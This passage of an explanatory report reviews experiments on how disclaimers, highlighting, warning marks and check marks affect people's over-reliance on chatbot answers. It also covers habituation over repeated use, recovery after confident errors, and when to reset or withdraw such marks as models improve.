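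Final accuracy is a poor measure of reliance because people can score well by following everything an accurate AI suggests. Sixteen of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review reported final accuracy.

These measures leave out questions on which the person and the chatbot agreed from the start. On those questions, a warning might still lead someone to drop a right answer, and a check mark might settle someone's doubts about a wrong one. The team should count these cases separately.

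### A disclaimer, highlighting and implied answers

Bo and colleagues used this kind of test to compare three ways of making people more careful. They gave 400 Americans four questions each, with advice from GPT-4o, now an old model. Two were difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. The other two asked how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a photographed jar. Participants received $1.28, plus up to 26 cents for accuracy.

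Each participant saw one of four versions of the advice:

- **Plain advice:** an answer with an explanation.
- **Blanket disclaimer:** the same advice, followed by a sentence that began "Remember to verify this information".
- **Highlighting:** the same advice, with red or pink behind words to which the model had given a low probability.
- **Implied answer:** an argument that pointed to an answer without stating it, or a calculation without its last step.

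On the logic questions, participants were right 36% of the time on their own and 46% of the time after seeing the advice, which the researchers had made right half the time. If participants had always chosen the right answer when either their own answer or the advice was right, they would have reached 62%.

| Logic questions | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
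| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Blanket disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Implied answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

The disclaimer, highlighting and implied answers all lowered over-reliance, although the drop with the disclaimer was borderline. Highlighting and implied answers also seemed to make people follow less of the correct advice. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio.

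The jars needed a different measure, because people can move part of the way towards a suggested number. The researchers used the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who first guesses 300, sees advice of 500 and ends at 400 has moved half the distance to the advice, which gives a weight of 0.5. The researchers counted advice as good if it was closer to the true number than the person's first guess. They calculated the results three times, each with a different definition of reliance: any movement towards the advice, movement of more than half the distance, or a nearly complete switch.

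When any movement toward the advice counted as following it, implied answers cut the share of bad advice followed from 85% to 57%, but they also cut the share of good advice followed from 91% to 67%. When only a nearly complete switch to the advice counted, the disclaimer cut the share of bad advice followed from 32% to 21%, and highlighting cut the share of good advice followed from 47% to 30%. None of the three changes significantly improved the ratio under any of the definitions.

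The disclaimer's success on the logic questions is weak evidence because it rests on only two questions. It was also the only significant result (p = 0.04) among 12 comparisons of the ratio, so it could easily be due to chance. The disclaimer was the same on right and wrong advice, so it could help people tell them apart only by making them think harder. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

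*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of how people handle false AI answers and finds that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of those studies, warning medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its advice on diagnoses. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail were more promising. A company that has measured such a weakness might do better to write "often wrong about doses for children" than "AI can make mistakes".

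Bo and colleagues showed participants their disclaimer only four times, but they expect people to stop noticing one that never changes. They suggest that disclaimers may work best for new or occasional users.

### Why trust and confidence ratings are not enough

Asking people whether the mark helped, instead of running these tests, can give the wrong answer. It would have done so in the experiment by Bo and colleagues, where people rated plain advice as the most helpful, although on the logic questions it led to the most over-reliance. On those questions, their confidence also rose more after bad decisions about the advice than after good ones.

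People can report less trust in an AI model without relying on it less. Martin-Boyle and colleagues compared PaperTrail, the interface that flags unsupported claims, with ordinary citations. The 26 participants' trust in the model averaged 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with citations. The researchers measured reliance by how much of the AI's text participants left unchanged, on a scale where 1 means no edits. It averaged 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with citations, a difference that could be due to chance.

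With ordinary citations, people who trusted the model more also changed less of its text (a correlation of 0.57). With PaperTrail the correlation was only 0.06, so trust ratings barely predicted how much of the text people changed. However, 26 participants are too few to rule out a modest change in behaviour, and PaperTrail took about 90 seconds to respond to a question, which left participants little time to edit.

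How much people edit the text is only a rough measure of how much they rely on it. A better test would plant errors in the text, then count how many of those errors people fix and how many correct statements they make wrong.

Ratings can also make it hard to tell what influenced people. In the skin-lesion experiment by Ventura and colleagues, 418 participants each read one of five introductions to the AI system. The most detailed one warned that blurring or rotating a photo could change the system's assessment of the same lesion. Each participant then judged one of five sets of 15 cases. The system did better on some sets than on others, so the experiment could compare the effect of stated limits with the effect of experience with the system.

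The researchers conclude that experience with the system mattered more than the introductions. They measured how far people's ratings were from the system's actual performance on the cases they saw. On average, the set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in this distance for trust ratings and 33% for accuracy estimates. The introductions explained only about another 3%.

The gap between people's ratings and the system's actual accuracy would differ between sets even if people didn't notice how accurate the system was. Someone who rates every set at 70% is 10 points off if the system was right 80% of the time and 20 points off if it was right 50% of the time. The set of cases explained only 6% to 7% of the variation in ratings, and the introductions explained about another 5%. The experiment therefore doesn't show that experience taught people much more than the stated limits did.

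Participants also hardly distinguished between trusting a prediction, finding it trustworthy and thinking it accurate. The correlations between these ratings were 0.87 or higher. Nobody had to act on a prediction, so the study can't show whether either kind of information changed reliance.

### What changes with repeated use

A test that lasts ten minutes measures how people respond to a new mark. After a few months they may have stopped seeing it, or come to depend on it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of people working with algorithms and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They propose a design that can detect them, which a team could adapt to marks by dividing people into four kinds of group:

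| Group | Good decisions in week 8 (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| Never sees the mark | 70% |
| Sees the mark for the first time in week 8 | 78% |
| Sees the mark from week 1 | 73% |
| Sees the mark from week 1 and loses it in week 8 | 66% |

The immediate effect of the mark is 78 − 70 = 8 percentage points. The habituation effect, which comes from having used the mark before, is 73 − 78 = −5 points. The total effect is their sum, 3 points. A short test would have found the 8-point gain and missed the decline. In the last group, people who had relied on the mark did worse without it than people who had never seen it. Wang and Baiocchi call this the skilling effect, here 66 − 70 = −4 points. In the full design, different groups start and stop in different weeks so the team can follow these effects over time.

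The team should randomly assign people to groups, rather than marks to individual answers. People who see marks on some answers may treat the unmarked ones differently, as Pennycook and colleagues found with news headlines, so the unmarked answers would no longer be a fair comparison.

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight financial decisions with AI advice. Among people who considered themselves experts, acceptance declined over the session, even though the advice was always sound. Some participants instead had an AI that was described as advising only when it could help, and that twice displayed "No advice available". On the last two decisions, where everyone got advice, the self-rated experts accepted 53% of it if their AI had sometimes withheld advice and 38% if it had always advised. Everyone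 else accepted 68% and 73%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Average acceptance across all participants was about 64% with either AI, so looking only at the average would have suggested that silence had no effect. A team testing a mark should therefore compare experienced and inexperienced users. The researchers also report exploratory evidence that silence made the self-rated experts more likely to accept advice that would improve their decisions, and made their decisions more accurate. The study did not test marks, but a product that marks every sentence may tire its expert users in a similar way.

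### How to tell that people ignore a mark

After release, a team can look for habituation in users' behavior. For example, users might open the source for 60% of answers with a warning and 10% of answers with a check mark in the first week. If those figures are 15% and 10% three months later, the warning now has little effect on whether users open the source. Other signs of habituation are that users copy answers with a warning as quickly as those with a check mark, or that hiding the mark from a random group of users doesn't change their behavior.

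Blanchard and colleagues recommend measuring separately whether people doubt an answer, check it, and use it. This helps locate the problem. People who no longer notice the triangle may need a clearer one. People who notice it but don't check the answer may need a quicker way to do so. If they check and still use wrong answers, the source may be hard to understand or may contain the same error.

Users can also rely on a mark too much, because more reliance is good only if the mark is accurate. If they almost never open the source for an answer with a check mark, and accept nearly all the answers that the team later finds were wrongly given one, they have stopped using their own judgement.

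People may also ignore a warning for a good reason. When most warnings are false and checking is hard, the cry-wolf effect is partly a sensible response. The team should find out how often its warnings are right before it makes them bigger or brighter.

### Recovery after a confident error

An early experiment suggests that a few false reassurances can do lasting damage to users' trust. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, had people play a betting game with a simulated AI. For each of 60 questions, participants saw the AI's answer and a confidence percentage, decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that decision, and then learned whether they had won. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers.

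The AI was normally right 70% of the time and was more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. After ten questions, one group saw five wrong answers in a row with confidence of 70% to 100%. They bet an average of 5 cents and judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 7 cents and 89% for people who saw no such errors. Another group saw five right answers with confidence of only 10% to 40%, which did less harm. Afterward, people earned about 4.0 cents per question if they had seen the confident errors, 4.2 if they had seen the unconfident right answers and 5.2 if they had seen neither.

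People's judgement recovered more than their willingness to bet. In the last 20 questions, those who had seen the five confident errors judged 90% of the answers correctly, close to the comparison group's 92%, but they bet an average of 5.3 cents, compared with 6.8. The researchers treat the bets as a measure of trust in the AI. However, people could also bet that an answer was wrong, so the bets may instead reflect how much they trusted their own reading of the confidence scores.

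When the confident errors were all in mathematics, or all in trivia, people also bet less on the other subject, though the drop was smaller. A false check mark on a drug dose might therefore make someone doubt a reliable check mark on an answer about houseplants.

Chatbot users might react less strongly, because they seldom learn that an answer was wrong. When they do, it may be through something worse than losing a few cents. A company that finds a run of false reassurances should fix the measurement before trying to win back trust, because any trust it regains while the fault remains would be misplaced.

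### When the model gets better

A mark can also stop working because the model improves. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong, and the checking program put a warning on 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, so 44% of warnings were correct. Suppose a new model gets only 10 of 1,000 answers wrong and the program still flags the same percentages of wrong and right answers. The program now gives 7 correct warnings and 99 false ones, so about 7% of warnings are correct.

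| | Old model | New model, same threshold | New model, fewer warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| True warnings | 70 | 7 | 5 |
| False warnings | 90 | 99 | 35 |
| Warnings that are correct | 44% | 7% | 12.5% |
| False reassurances | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| Check marks that are correct | 96.4% | 99.7% | 99.5% |

The program is as good as before at telling right answers from wrong ones. But users of the new model see 14 false warnings for every true one, and may learn to ignore them all. The check mark is also less informative than before, because it only raises the chance that the new model's answer is right from 99% to 99.7%.

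The last column uses the "few warnings" threshold from the earlier example, at which the program flags half of the wrong answers and about 3.5% of the right ones. Whether the team should switch to it depends on the stakes. The next table shows the total loss from 1,000 answers, measured in checks, if users look up every answer with a warning and accept the rest:

| New model | An error costs 5 checks | An error costs 20 checks | An error costs 50 checks |
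|---|---|---|---|
| Same threshold | 121 | 166 | 256 |
| Fewer warnings | 65 | 140 | 290 |
| No marks, accept everything | 50 | 200 | 500 |

For low-stakes questions, users are now better off without the mark. For medium stakes, the team should reset the threshold to give fewer warnings. When one error is as bad as having to do 50 checks, the old threshold is still better than the reset one, even though 93% of its warnings are false. That holds only if people keep checking, so the product would have to make checks very quick or do them itself.

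The calculation may also overstate how well the checking program performs, because a better model's remaining errors may be harder to detect. If the program caught only 3 of the 10 errors and still flagged 99 correct answers, a warning would be right about 3% of the time.

Switching models may also change the confidence scores. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows mathematically that people can sometimes make better decisions with a less accurate AI if its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones more clearly. This is another reason to measure the scores again after each switch, even when the new model is more accurate.

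The program's detection rate is harder to measure when errors are rarer. A random sample of 1,000 answers from the new model contains only about ten errors. If the program catches seven of them, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. To know the rate to within about ten percentage points, the team would need roughly 80 errors, which means checking about 8,000 answers for correctness.

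### When to reset the threshold or withdraw the mark

A team should reconsider the threshold whenever the model, the checking program or the kind of question changes, and whenever the share of warnings that are correct drifts from its level before release. Resetting the threshold helps if the score still separates right answers from wrong ones and a different threshold would reduce the loss.

If the score behind the mark no longer separates correct answers from wrong ones, changing the threshold won't help, and the team should withdraw the mark until it has a better measurement. It should also withdraw the mark if users would lose less by accepting every answer or checking every answer, or if a randomised comparison large enough to detect a useful benefit finds none. For drug doses, a few check marks on wrong answers may be reason enough to remove the check mark immediately while keeping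 the warning.

People who are used to the warning triangle may take its absence as approval, so the company should tell users when it stops marking answers. Unless the mark is doing harm, the company can first remove it for a small random group and check whether that group makes worse decisions than people who never had it.
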